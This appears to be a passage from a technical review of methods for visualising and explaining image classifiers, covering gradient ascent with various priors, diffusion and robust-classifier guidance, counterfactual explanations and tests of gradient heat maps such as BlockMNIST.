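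An inaccurate classifier can still produce a convincing change. The CelebA network detected 86% of moustaches but also produced false positives on 24% of the faces without one. Only about 4% of the faces have a moustache, so nearly nine in ten of its positive predictions were wrong. The standard network missed more than half the moustaches but produced false positives on only 1% of the faces without one.

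The counterfactuals were much weaker on ImageNet, and Serrurier and colleagues report in the appendix that the model produces no significant ones. They suggest that a transport plan may be hard to define for every pair among 1,000 classes. The loss is also different on ImageNet. Each class has its own output, which separates it from a mixture of the other classes, weighted according to the network's current outputs. The theorems cover only two classes. The hinge term had a weight of 500 on ImageNet, compared with 5 to 20 on the smaller datasets, so the transport term may have had little influence.

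Gradient ascent on the same ImageNet network still produced recognisable goldfish and butterflies, while the standard ResNet-50's images were noisy. The theorems don't explain this, because they describe the gradient at images from the classes and on the lines between partners, not at arbitrary starting points. A network can also respond differently to such generated images than to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues trained a detector that distinguished feature visualisations of a robust ResNet-50 from photographs with 99.19% accuracy. They also manipulated a robust ResNet-50 so that the visualisations of different units looked nearly identical. A Lipschitz constant of 1 guarantees similar responses to a generated image and a photograph only when the two images are close.

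### Agreement with human attention

In the ClickMe dataset, people marked the parts of ImageNet photographs that mattered for recognising the object. Serrurier and colleagues compared these marks with saliency maps, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel. Their score is the average rank correlation between the two, divided by the agreement among people, so 1 means that a network's maps match people's marks as well as those marks match one another.

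| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.0% | 0.03 |
| Swin transformer | 85.2% | 0.03 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 trained to imitate human maps | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Larger 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The 1-Lipschitz networks scored higher than a network trained to match human maps. The tie between the standard and adversarially trained networks is less informative, because the adversarially trained one was probably only slightly robust. Strong adversarial training usually lowers a ResNet-50's accuracy far more than this network's fell. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the Lipschitz limit from that of the transport loss, since the 1-Lipschitz networks had both.

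Serrurier and colleagues take the result as a sign that their networks rely less on spurious cues. That is plausible, since if a network recognised cows by the grass, its maps should miss the cow. But a map that only outlined the main object would also score well, whatever features the network used. Agreement may not make the maps useful either. Fel, one of the paper's authors, reports in the thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2024) that saliency maps and similar methods helped real users little in complex cases.

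Another of their measurements tests more directly what the network relies on. They replaced a fifth of each image with random values and measured how strongly the drop in output correlated with the importance the saliency map gave to the replaced parts. On ImageNet the correlation was 0.240 for the 1-Lipschitz network and 0.004 for the standard one. For a classifier of cats and dogs, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.091 and 0.080. The maps of the 1-Lipschitz networks therefore carry some information about the networks' decisions, but they only weakly predict the effect of removing parts of an image.

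### The model's rule or the shape of the data

The transport loss directly rewards a gradient that points along the line between the classes, so finding such a gradient after training is partly a check that training worked. For plain transport, Korotin and colleagues prove that if every image has to move, all optimal functions have the same gradient at almost every starting image. A perfectly trained network's gradient would then depend only on the two classes and the distance measure. The picture would faithfully show the direction in which the output changes fastest, but one could in principle compute it from the data without the network.

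The choice of distance matters because transport compares images pixel by pixel. Suppose each dog photograph is a copy of a cat photograph, except that 1,000 pixel values around the nose change by 0.5 and the other 149,528 are 0.05 brighter. The faint brightening accounts for 60% of the squared length of the transport direction. The optimal 1-Lipschitz network therefore responds mostly to brightness, and its counterfactual correctly shows this. A standard classifier trained on the same photographs could use the nose alone, in which case this counterfactual would misdescribe it.

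In a real dataset, each class consists of finitely many photographs, so the theorem's partner z is another photograph in the dataset. At the exact optimum for the training set, following the gradient would fade one photograph into another, and the image at the boundary would show both superimposed.

Serrurier and colleagues report that, for a cat, the gradient shows that the classifier mainly uses eye colour and nose size. Their networks have apparently learned a simple direction that works for many images at once, rather than the exact matching between training photographs. The convolutional layers probably contribute, because they apply the same weights across the whole image. The most informative thing these pictures show about the network may therefore be how it departs from the theorem's optimum.

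### Accuracy and scale in 2025 and 2026

Lipschitz networks have grown considerably since these experiments. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one and two billion parameters. Their design replaces convolutions with orthogonal matrices and shifts that move activations to neighbouring positions, neither of which changes distances. Certified accuracy in the table is the share of ImageNet test images that a network provably classifies correctly under any change of distance up to 36/255 (about 0.14).

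| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet with extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

For a distance of 1, a separately trained LipNeXt reached 41.0% accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training set and reached 92.7% accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at a distance of 0.14.

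The older transport-trained network reached 70% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with LipNeXt's 57%, but its margin was only 0.05, so meeting the training target guaranteed that its decision would stay the same only within that distance of an image. Larger guarantees lower accuracy because, as Chiron and colleagues explain, a network with a low Lipschitz constant can't follow class probabilities that change sharply between similar images.

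*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the method to labelling every pixel of an image. Transformers remain difficult because their attention layers multiply functions of the input by one another and so have no upper limit on their slope. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at distances comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Apparently no one has published a test of whether the larger networks produce recognisable images or counterfactuals. Hu and colleagues evaluate accuracy, certificates and training speed. Brau and colleagues list uses beyond robustness that include image generation, image reconstruction, audio and privacy, but not explanation. LipNeXt's training loss has no transport term, so the theorems about direction don't apply to it. Running gradient ascent on LipNeXt would help show whether the recognisable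 goldfish came from the Lipschitz limit or from the transport loss.

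## Experiments that add a prior to the sampler

Researchers can also leave the classifier alone and change how they follow its gradient. Most such methods add a prior, an assumption about what natural images look like. A stronger prior produces more natural pictures but makes it harder to tell which parts of a picture come from the classifier.

Even a simple penalty, like the one Simonyan and colleagues put on the image's squared length, is a prior. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the picture then reflects the penalty as well as the network. For example, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels makes the picture smooth whether or not the network responds to smoothness.

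### Jitter and the Fourier basis

Early methods suppressed static by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues) points out that this also removes real detail, such as edges. Filtering the gradient instead of the image removes less of this detail, because fine patterns can still appear if the gradient consistently reinforces them.

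Olah and colleagues added a prior using the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves. They adjusted the waves instead of the pixels and gave the coarse waves more weight, so each step changed broad shapes more than fine texture. They also randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image as they followed the gradient, which favours images that still score highly after small changes of this kind.

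With random shifts, the method climbs the average of the classifier's output over the shifts instead of the output itself. For example, if the logit for a two-pixel image is 2a − b and a random shift swaps the pixels half the time, the average of 2a − b and 2b − a is (a + b)/2. Its gradient is (0.5, 0.5), so the climb brightens both pixels equally, as in a natural image. But every logit of the form a + c(a − b) has the same average, so the finished picture contains no information about c.

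Olah and colleagues used about a dozen transformations to get clear pictures from VGG, a 2014 network. Fel and Boissin's team found that no number of transformations was enough for more recent networks. They made pictures of all 1,000 ImageNet classes from a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, the pictures had far more energy in fine waves than photographs do. Pictures from VGG did not have this excess.

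### Fixing the frequency magnitudes

Their own method, MACO, removes the excess by constraining the waves that make up an image. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). MACO fixes each magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases, on the grounds that people recognise objects mainly by phase. It also crops the image at random and adds noise at every step.

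The pictures transferred better to other networks. Six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the MACO images made from a ResNet, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with the older Fourier method. Removing one component at a time from MACO on another network, FlexiViT, shows where the improvement in realism comes from:

| Method | FID | Logit reached |
|---|---|---|
| MACO with crops and noise | 208.1 | 5.1 |
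| MACO with noise only | 299.2 | 8.2 |
| MACO with neither | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier method with transformations | 259.0 | 3.2 |
| Fourier method without transformations | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Without random transformations, fixing the magnitudes did not improve the FID. Most of the gain came from cropping. The crops keep about a quarter of the image on average, so a picture scores well only if the class is visible almost everywhere in it. This may explain the repeated copies of an object that often fill these pictures. The transformations also more than halved the logit, so the more natural images did not have the highest logits.

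MACO's images depend on more than the network under study, because the magnitudes come from photographs and the crops change the function that the method climbs. In the two-pixel example, where natural images have a = b, the average magnitude of the difference between the pixels is zero, so MACO could only produce two equal pixels. Fel and colleagues are therefore too generous when they regard methods like theirs as faithful because they use no learned model of images and depend only on the network. They do acknowledge that showing a spurious feature may require an image whose frequencies are unlike a photograph's.

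### Adding up images at many scales

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, got natural-looking pictures from unmodified CLIP models, although plain gradient ascent on CLIP produces static. They write the image as a sum of components P_r at resolutions r from 1×1 to 224×224, each enlarged to full size:

image = ½ + ½ tanh(Σ_r enlarge(P_r))

The tanh keeps the pixel values between 0 and 1. The method adjusts all the components at once to bring CLIP's encoding of the image closer to its encoding of a caption. It takes 100 steps, each averaged over 32 shifted and noisy copies of the image, and usually combines three CLIP models.

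This sum changes the direction of each step but rules out almost no images, because the 224×224 component could form any picture on its own. Suppose a two-pixel image (a, b) is the sum of one value shared by both pixels and a separate value for each. The gradient of 2a − b with respect to the separate values is (2, −1), so a step of size η adds η(2, −1) to the image. The gradient with respect to the shared value is 2 − 1 = 1, so the same step also adds η to both pixels. The total change is η(3, 0). Compared with a step on the separate values alone, the part that brightens both pixels equally is three times as large, and the part that makes them differ is unchanged.

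At full size, the 1×1 component collects the gradient from all 50,176 pixel positions, so it moves the overall colour 50,176 times as far as the finest component does. Fine static isn't amplified this way, and the process stops after 100 steps. Fort and Whitaker report that the finished pictures have the frequency spectrum of natural images, but this is weak evidence about CLIP, since the sum favours coarse structure whatever network supplies the gradient.

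The content of the pictures is more informative, because the method drew recognisable versions of volcanoes and the Swiss flag, and a preference for coarse structure contains no information about either. It also recovered the main elements of a photograph from CLIP's encoding, which has only 512 numbers. This is good evidence that CLIP contains a lot of information about what things look like. Some CLIP models gave much worse pictures for no obvious reason, which suggests that the network matters as well as the sampler.

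It is weaker evidence about how CLIP classifies, because static can score just as highly. The prompts also shaped the results. Fort and Whitaker added terms that rewarded the look of computer-rendered scenes, and others that discouraged written text because the caption tended to appear as words inside the picture. The finished pictures therefore don't show this fact about CLIP.

### Matching the statistics of real photographs

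*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until the activations it produces inside the network have the same distribution as those of real reference images, instead of adjusting it to maximise the output. The references are random photographs of the class when the target is a class, and the image patches that activate the unit most when the target is a hidden unit.

The method compares each channel's activations by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 at three positions in the generated image, and 2, 5 and 1 in the reference. The smallest generated value gets the smallest reference value as its target, and so on, so the targets are 1, 5 and 2. The loss is the mean squared difference from these targets. It penalizes an image full of repeated eyes, because a real photograph has only a few strong eye activations. The loss also ignores where in the image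 the values occur, which may be one reason the method has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

The table gives the results for a ResNet-50. The last column is the share of images that a separate CLIP model assigned to the right class.

| Method | Recognised by the ResNet-50 | FID | Recognised by CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 422.4 | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 360.7 | 12.9% |
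| DeepInversion | 100.0% | 35.8 | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 58.8 | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | – | – | 69.1% |

CLIP recognised VITAL's images almost as often as real photographs. But the basic loss for a class contains only the reference photographs and the network's activations for them, not the class's logit, so with photographs of teapots as references for "cat", the method would draw a teapot. If most photographs of cows show grass, the picture will show grass even if the classifier does not use it. VITAL's class pictures therefore show which properties of the photographs the network's layers encode, but not which of those properties affect the decision.

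Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for hidden units, since a unit that detects beaks may have grass in most of its reference patches. They therefore weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. The picture then depends on the unit, but also on how accurate the relevance estimates are.

### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a much stronger prior, because it has learned the score of real images, ∇log p(x). Guidance adds a multiple β of the gradient of some output s:

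∇log p(x) + β∇s(x) = ∇log [p(x) exp(β s(x))]

The sum is the score of a density proportional to p(x) exp(β s(x)), which is high for images that are both plausible and strongly activating. If s(x) is the log-probability of class y and β is 1, this expression becomes p(x) p(y | x), which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(x | y), the density of images in that class.

Suppose images have a single input x with a standard normal prior, and let s(x) = x and β = 2. Apart from a constant, the new log-density is

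−x²/2 + 2x = −(x − 2)²/2 + 2

This is a normal distribution with mean 2 and, as before, a standard deviation of 1. Guidance has shifted the whole distribution, whereas gradient ascent on the same expression would return the single point 2.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new distribution q is from the prior p. It is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q, in units called nats. Here log(q/p) is 2x − 2 and the average of x is 2, so the KL divergence is 2 nats.

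Zhou and colleagues argue that this is the right way to visualise a feature, because no other distribution with the same average activation is closer to the prior. The proof is short. Let q_β be the guided density, Z its normalising constant and m its average activation. Since log(q_β/p) = βs − log Z, any other distribution q with the same average activation satisfies

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βm − log Z

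The last two terms are the same for every such q, and the first is zero only when q equals q_β. In the example, the last two terms come to 4 − 2 = 2 nats. Keeping only the samples from the prior with x above 1.57, which is the top 5.8%, also gives an average of 2, but the resulting distribution diverges from the prior by 2.85 nats. The common practice of showing the photographs that most strongly activate a unit resembles this cut-off.

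### Tests on DINOv3

A guided sampler needs a gradient at every stage, but its early images are almost pure noise, and most networks weren't trained on such images. To avoid evaluating s on noisy images, Zhou and colleagues propose EnergyDPS, which estimates the finished image at each stage, computes s there and backpropagates to the noisy image. The exact gradient would use the average of exp(βs) over the finished images that could result, rather than the value of s at one estimate. The two gradients agree in the normal example because s is linear, but they generally differ in a deep network.

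They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images without labels. They decomposed one layer's activations into features, only a few of which are active for any image, and then made pictures for 100 features. One of the methods they compared, DiffExplainer, adjusts a diffusion model's text prompt until the images activate the feature. They tuned all three methods to reach similar activations. QualiCLIP and NRQM are automatic measures of image quality. The last column is the average rating, from 1 to 4, that four people gave for how clearly a set of pictures showed a shared concept.

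| Method | Activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 4.49 | 1.92 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 6.75 | 1.95 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 6.78 | 2.92 |

Two AI models also gave EnergyDPS the highest clarity scores, and the raters' written descriptions of its pictures agreed slightly more. But a diffusion model produces good-looking images whatever guides it, so the quality measures are weak evidence about the feature. The clarity scores are more relevant, though people can also agree on a wrong description. A stronger test would be whether the descriptions predict how strongly the feature responds to new photographs. Zhou and colleagues warn that a natural-image prior may hide unnatural patterns that the model responds to.

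### Why robust classifiers guide better

Guidance began as a way to make better images, not to explain classifiers, and its users soon ran into unreliable gradients. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) gives two reasons why a standard classifier is a poor guide. Training for accuracy does not determine the classifier's gradients, and following them can amount to an adversarial attack. The attack may even fool the network used to compute the FID, improving the score without improving the images.

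They trained a robust classifier for the purpose. It takes the noise level as an input, and its training images contain both Gaussian noise and an adversarial change. The attack on each image stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, because a full attack on a very noisy image would overwhelm the network early in training. They then generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures with each type of guidance:

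| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Standard classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. Both classifiers made the images more realistic but less varied. Measured by FID, the standard classifier gave 96% of the improvement that the robust one gave. However, the standard classifier had also been trained on noisy images, which makes gradients more recognisable, so it was not entirely standard.

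The FID might not be reliable here, so Kawar and colleagues also asked people to compare 200 pairs of images, each pair generated with the same class and random seed. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the robust classifier's image and 32.4% the standard one's, a modest preference for the robust classifier.

Their theoretical explanation is less convincing than these results. They argue that nobody can change an adversarially trained classifier's gradients arbitrarily, because any change would affect the attack and hence the training loss. But adversarial training doesn't constrain a term added equally to every logit. Such a term doesn't harm guidance, which uses log-probabilities, but a fine ripple in the log-probabilities could. If a ripple changes the loss by at most 0.01 at every image, it also changes the worst loss near an image by at most 0.01, however steep the ripple is. Adversarial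 training therefore doesn't rule out such ripples in principle, even if it produces few of them in practice.

*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) gives similar evidence from a different task. It improves a flow model, which turns noise into images by following a learned velocity. It trains a classifier to distinguish the model's half-finished images from real photographs run backwards through the same flow, then uses the classifier's gradient to correct the half-finished images. The gradient was unstable without adversarial training, and further corrections helped inconsistently. When the classifier was adversarially trained, one correction lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 4.34 to 3.57. The robust classifier's gradient was therefore useful here, but a network that learned the score directly did slightly better, at 3.45.

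### Counterfactuals measured by a second network

A robust network can also help explain a standard one. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) look for a small, meaningful change to an image that makes a standard VGG-19 classifier switch its label, for example from "cat" to "dog". An image generator, StyleGAN, provides the possible images, and a robust ResNet-50 measures the distances between them.

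The method begins with a path of generated images from the original cat to a real photograph of a dog. It then adjusts the images in between to minimise an energy, the sum of the squared changes in the robust network's activations between consecutive images. Many small steps give a lower energy than one large step. For example, covering a distance of 1 in ten equal steps gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, compared with 1 for a single step. The result approximates a geodesic, the shortest path on a curved surface.

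Next, the method lets the dog end of the path move and adds the VGG-19's classification loss there. From time to time, it finds the point closest to the original that the VGG-19 labels "dog" and makes that the new end. The researchers say it is essential to start from a real dog, because methods that start only from the cat often stop at an adversarial example.

On animal photographs, the finished images changed the label 95% of the time and had an FID of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods. They were closer to the originals by several measures of visual similarity, including one based on a different robust network. REVISE, an earlier method, stayed closer by ordinary pixel distance and changed the label 98% of the time, but Zaher and colleagues count its results as failures because they are adversarial examples.

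However, REVISE's result accurately shows that a change a person would hardly notice is enough to switch the VGG-19's label. The geodesic method is designed to avoid such changes. Its first stage does not use the VGG-19, and in the second stage the VGG-19 mainly determines where along the path the label changes. The dog's features come from the generator, the dog photograph and the robust network. If a second classifier changed its label at about the same place for a different reason, its counterfactual would look much the same.

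### Separating the classifier from the prior

Every strong prior has this difficulty, and its effect is easy to calculate for guidance. Suppose a diffusion model's images vary in how cow-like the animal is (u) and how much grass there is (v). Each variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 because cows usually stand on grass. If the prior is normal and the output is linear, guidance moves the average image by β times the covariance matrix times the gradient.

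A classifier with the output u ignores grass, and its gradient is (1, 0). With β = 2, the average image moves to (2, 1.8), so the pictures show cows on plenty of grass. A classifier with the output v responds only to grass, and its average image is (1.8, 2). The two classifiers respond to different features, but their pictures look almost the same. The samples correctly show what natural images with a high output look like, but not what raises the output.

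The simplest control is to set β to zero and keep the same random seed. Anything that already appears in the unguided image cannot be due to the classifier. Kawar and colleagues' diffusion model receives the class label as an input, so their "unguided" images already show the right class and the classifier only refines them. But this control can't solve the problem with the grass, because the unguided average is (0, 0), so all 1.8 units of added grass would appear to come from a classifier that ignores grass.

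If the trained classifier is replaced with an untrained one of the same design, any smoothness, symmetry or natural spectrum that remains must come from the sampler, the architecture or both. Fort and Whitaker compared different samplers but used trained CLIP models throughout, so their comparison doesn't separate these sources. The test must also account for scale, because an untrained network's outputs may vary much less than a trained one's, and the same β would then have a weaker effect. Matching the KL divergence from the prior would be fairer than using the same β.

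A third control compares two trained classifiers using the same seed and prior. In the cow example, their average images differ by (0.2, −0.2). The signs are right, since the first classifier responds more to the animal and less to the grass, but the difference would be hard to see. Guiding the sampler with the difference between the outputs, u − v, makes it visible. With β = 10, the average image is (1, −1), a cow with unusually little grass. Such images are rare under the prior, so this guidance moves the samples 10 nats from the prior instead of 2.

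Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein applied this idea to real classifiers in *DiG-IN* (2024). They started with an image that Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated from the prompt "a photograph of" a class. They then adjusted the model's starting noise and text conditioning to raise one classifier's probability for the class and lower another's. They showed the starting image beside the result, so it also serves as the unguided control.

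Images generated to favour a robust vision transformer over a standard one kept the objects' shapes but lost most of their texture. This fits earlier findings that robust networks rely more on shape. For one cabbage, the robust network's probability rose from 0.57 to 0.82 while the standard network's fell from 0.95 to zero. The standard network's drop is less informative, because an optimiser can fool such a network even when it works through an image generator, as the adversarial examples in the work on geodesics show.

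Augustin and colleagues' other main comparison has stronger support. They generated images to which CLIP, which chooses the class whose name best matches the image, would give a higher class probability than a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. The images for "wooden spoon" showed ordinary spoons on wooden tables, and those for "steel arch bridge" showed stone bridges. They then searched for real images of the same things and found the same mistakes. For two real images of spoons on wooden tables, CLIP gave "wooden spoon" probabilities of 0.94 and 0.99, while the ConvNeXt gave at most 0.07. CLIP also labels 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges.

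## Tests in which the right answer is known

Generated pictures suggested that CLIP makes mistakes about spoons and bridges, and Augustin and colleagues confirmed this by finding real images that it got wrong. That kind of search can't reveal a feature that the generated pictures leave out. To detect such omissions, researchers need a classifier whose cues they already know. They can build images from separate parts, only one of which carries information about the label. They can also plant a cue in the training photographs, such as a coloured square on every sheep, and then check that adding or removing it changes the network's answers. The check is needed because a network may not use every cue in its data.

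Most of these tests examine the gradient at a given image rather than a picture made by gradient ascent. They are still relevant to such pictures because every step of the ascent follows a gradient of this kind.

### Masking pixels and retraining

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the assumption behind most gradient heat maps, which is that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. For ordinary photographs nobody knows which pixels matter, so they began with an indirect test called DiffROAR:

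1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient of the predicted class's logit.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%. Set all other pixels to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same design on each copy, and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
4. Subtract the second accuracy from the first.

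A positive score means the pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label. A random ranking scores zero on average. Without the retraining, a network could fail on masked images just because they differ from the images it was trained on.

Standard networks did poorly. Small fully connected networks had positive scores on SVHN (photographed house numbers) but did no better than a random ranking on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes). ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet did worse than random whenever the masks kept less than 40% of the pixels. New networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

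Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and training against larger changes raised the scores. For one such network on SVHN, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with the top 5% of pixels than with the bottom 5%. For three other convolutional designs, using 20% of the pixels, Shah and colleagues report scores of about −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training. The ResNets' results were similar when the ranking used the gradient of the loss, so an arbitrary function added to all the logits can't explain them, because it doesn't affect the loss.

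DiffROAR measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, which may not be what the original network used. Shah and colleagues assume that both networks learn the same features, and they name this assumption as the method's main limitation. The shape of a mask can also reveal the class, whatever the remaining pixels contain. They therefore turned to images in which they had chosen where to put the information.

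### BlockMNIST

Each BlockMNIST image has two 28-by-28 blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains the same square with diagonal lines in every image. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

Standard and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Blacking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks' decisions depended on the digit. But the standard networks had large gradients in both blocks, so a heat map of them would have marked the null block as important. The adversarially trained networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

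Shah and colleagues suspected that the cause was the digit's changing position. In their explanation, which they call feature leakage, the gradient at one image also marks places where other training images have informative features. To test this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The gradients of standard networks then marked the digit and left the null block almost blank.

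They also ruled out leftover randomness from the initial weights as the cause, since the gradients before and after training were uncorrelated. Four other heat-map methods showed the same leakage in standard networks. So did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noise, at each of three noise levels, so this averaging didn't have the effect that adversarial training had.

### How leakage arises

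A simplified dataset shows how this happens. Each image has ten inputs. One of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are 0. The sum of the first five inputs classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 on all five, whichever one is nonzero.

Shah and colleagues proved that a neural network can end up with the same pattern. They considered a ReLU network with one infinitely wide hidden layer and a slightly noisy version of the data. If training converges, it produces a network with the largest possible margin for the size of its weights. Because the signal is equally likely to be in any of the five places, weighting them equally achieves a given margin with the smallest weights. They proved that at least one such maximum-margin network has a gradient that is equally large in all five places and zero in the rest. A trained network with 10,000 hidden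 units had this pattern too.

The sum is also easy to attack. Suppose the image, without its five uninformative inputs, is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.35. Lowering all five of these inputs by 0.35 reduces the sum from 1 to −0.75 and flips the decision. A more robust function moves every input 0.35 closer to zero, stopping at zero, and then adds up the results. Under the same attack, the first input falls to 0.65 and contributes 0.3, while the others contribute nothing, so the decision doesn't change. At the original image, this function's gradient is 1 on the first input and 0 on the others. The network that Shah and colleagues trained against attacks of this size also had a large gradient only where the signal was. They conjectured, but could not prove, that adversarial training always has this result.

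Gradient smoothness does not explain why the leakage disappears in this example. The sum has a constant gradient, so it is as smooth as a function can be, and averaging its gradient over noise has no effect. The robust function's gradient jumps at 0.35. However, a penalty on the gradient's length at the training images would favour the robust function. When that function is scaled to give an output of 1 at the image above, its gradient has a length of 1.54, compared with 2.24 for the sum.

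Some leakage may be correct. If we add slight Gaussian noise to these images, we can calculate the gradient of the best possible classifier's log-odds. At (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) it is proportional to (1, ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). If such an image came from the negative class, its −1 would most likely be in one of the other four places, hidden by noise, so lowering any of those inputs makes the negative class more plausible. The signal theorem therefore doesn't hold exactly when the signal moves from image to image.

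Whether leakage is an error depends on what the gradient is meant to explain. The gradient in the null block correctly shows that drawing a digit there would change the output, and Shah and colleagues describe it as reflecting such counterfactual changes. But it is misleading about why the network classified the actual image as it did. Gradient ascent towards "0" might draw a zero in both blocks. The result would accurately show what raises the output, although no training image looks like it and one zero is enough for the decision.

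### An added letter

Srinivas and colleagues adapted this design to test their hypothesis that robust networks have gradients that lie on the signal. They placed a handwritten digit above or below a fixed letter "A", which carries no information about the digit. They then added noise to the digit alone or to the letter alone and measured how much the output changed, instead of looking at heat maps. For small noise, this amounts to measuring how the gradient divides between the digit and the letter.

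A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much greater in an adversarially trained one. Leakage is therefore a matter of degree, and robust training increases a difference that standard training already produces. This supports the hypothesis, but only in an easy case, because the letter never varies and never overlaps the digit. Backgrounds in photographs vary, overlap the object, and often carry some information about the class.

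### Exchanging gradients between networks

In Srinivas and Fleuret's exchange test, gradients from smoothed networks were better than a standard network's own gradients at identifying the pixels the standard network didn't need. Smoothed networks had also done well when each network's pixels were ranked with its own gradients, but that might have been only because they tolerated damaged images better. The exchange test controls for this by having the same standard network classify all the damaged images. That network lost the most accuracy when the pixels were ranked with gradients from the network trained with the opposite of score matching.

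One reading is that smooth gradients better estimate features that all of these networks share. If a smoothed network and the standard one both recognise a bicycle by its wheels, the smoothed network's gradient could show more reliably that both use the wheels.

The other reading is that smooth gradients describe the data, showing where the object is regardless of which features a network uses to recognise it. Srinivas and Fleuret lean towards this reading. They recommend smoothed networks to anyone who must use logit gradients, because they say these networks' gradients more reliably estimate the gradients of the data distribution. They add that the result isn't directly related to how the classifier decides.

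The test can't distinguish these interpretations, because they predict the same result whenever the networks rely on the same parts of the image. The shape of the masks may also have contributed, since masking with a smooth map tends to remove whole regions of background, whereas masking with a noisy map removes scattered pixels everywhere, including from the object. When Shah and colleagues ran DiffROAR without retraining, a procedure similar to this test, the results varied between architectures and datasets. Blurring the standard network's map before ranking the pixels would be a useful control.

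An edge map would be another comparison, since it doesn't depend on any network. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 heat-map methods on networks trained to give a wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain small patch. On images with the patch, most of the methods struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

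A recent measure has the same ambiguity as the exchange test. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) takes altered images that change a classifier's answer and scores them by the share that also change a retrained copy's answer. This is meant to exclude adversarial noise that works only on one set of weights. But if the original network learned an unusual cue that the copy did not, an image that correctly shows that cue lowers the score.

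### When smoothing replaces the model

The exchange test applied a smoothed network's gradients to a standard network. Using pictures from a robust classifier to explain an ordinary one is similar, and the two classifiers may not use the same features.

Suppose images contain a strong cue of size 1 that matches the label 90% of the time and a faint cue of size 0.1 that always matches it. A standard classifier can reach 100% accuracy with the faint cue alone. If an attacker can change each input by 0.3, the faint cue is useless, so the best robust classifier relies on the strong cue and is right 90% of the time. The robust classifier's gradient correctly shows the strong cue, but it would be wrong as an explanation of the standard classifier.

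Real networks probably differ in this way. The experiment in which a model learned useful patterns from adversarial examples alone suggests that standard classifiers use faint cues. Adversarial training penalises reliance on such cues. Wong and colleagues suggest that this reliance may be why pictures from standard networks are hard to read. Their standard ResNet-50 was 74.0% accurate on ImageNet and their robust one 61.2%, so the two must give different answers for at least 12.8% of the test images.

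Equal accuracy also wouldn't show that two classifiers have learned the same function. In the simplified dataset, the sum of five inputs and its robust counterpart agree on every training image. But if all five inputs are 0.3, the sum is 1.5 and the robust function is 0.

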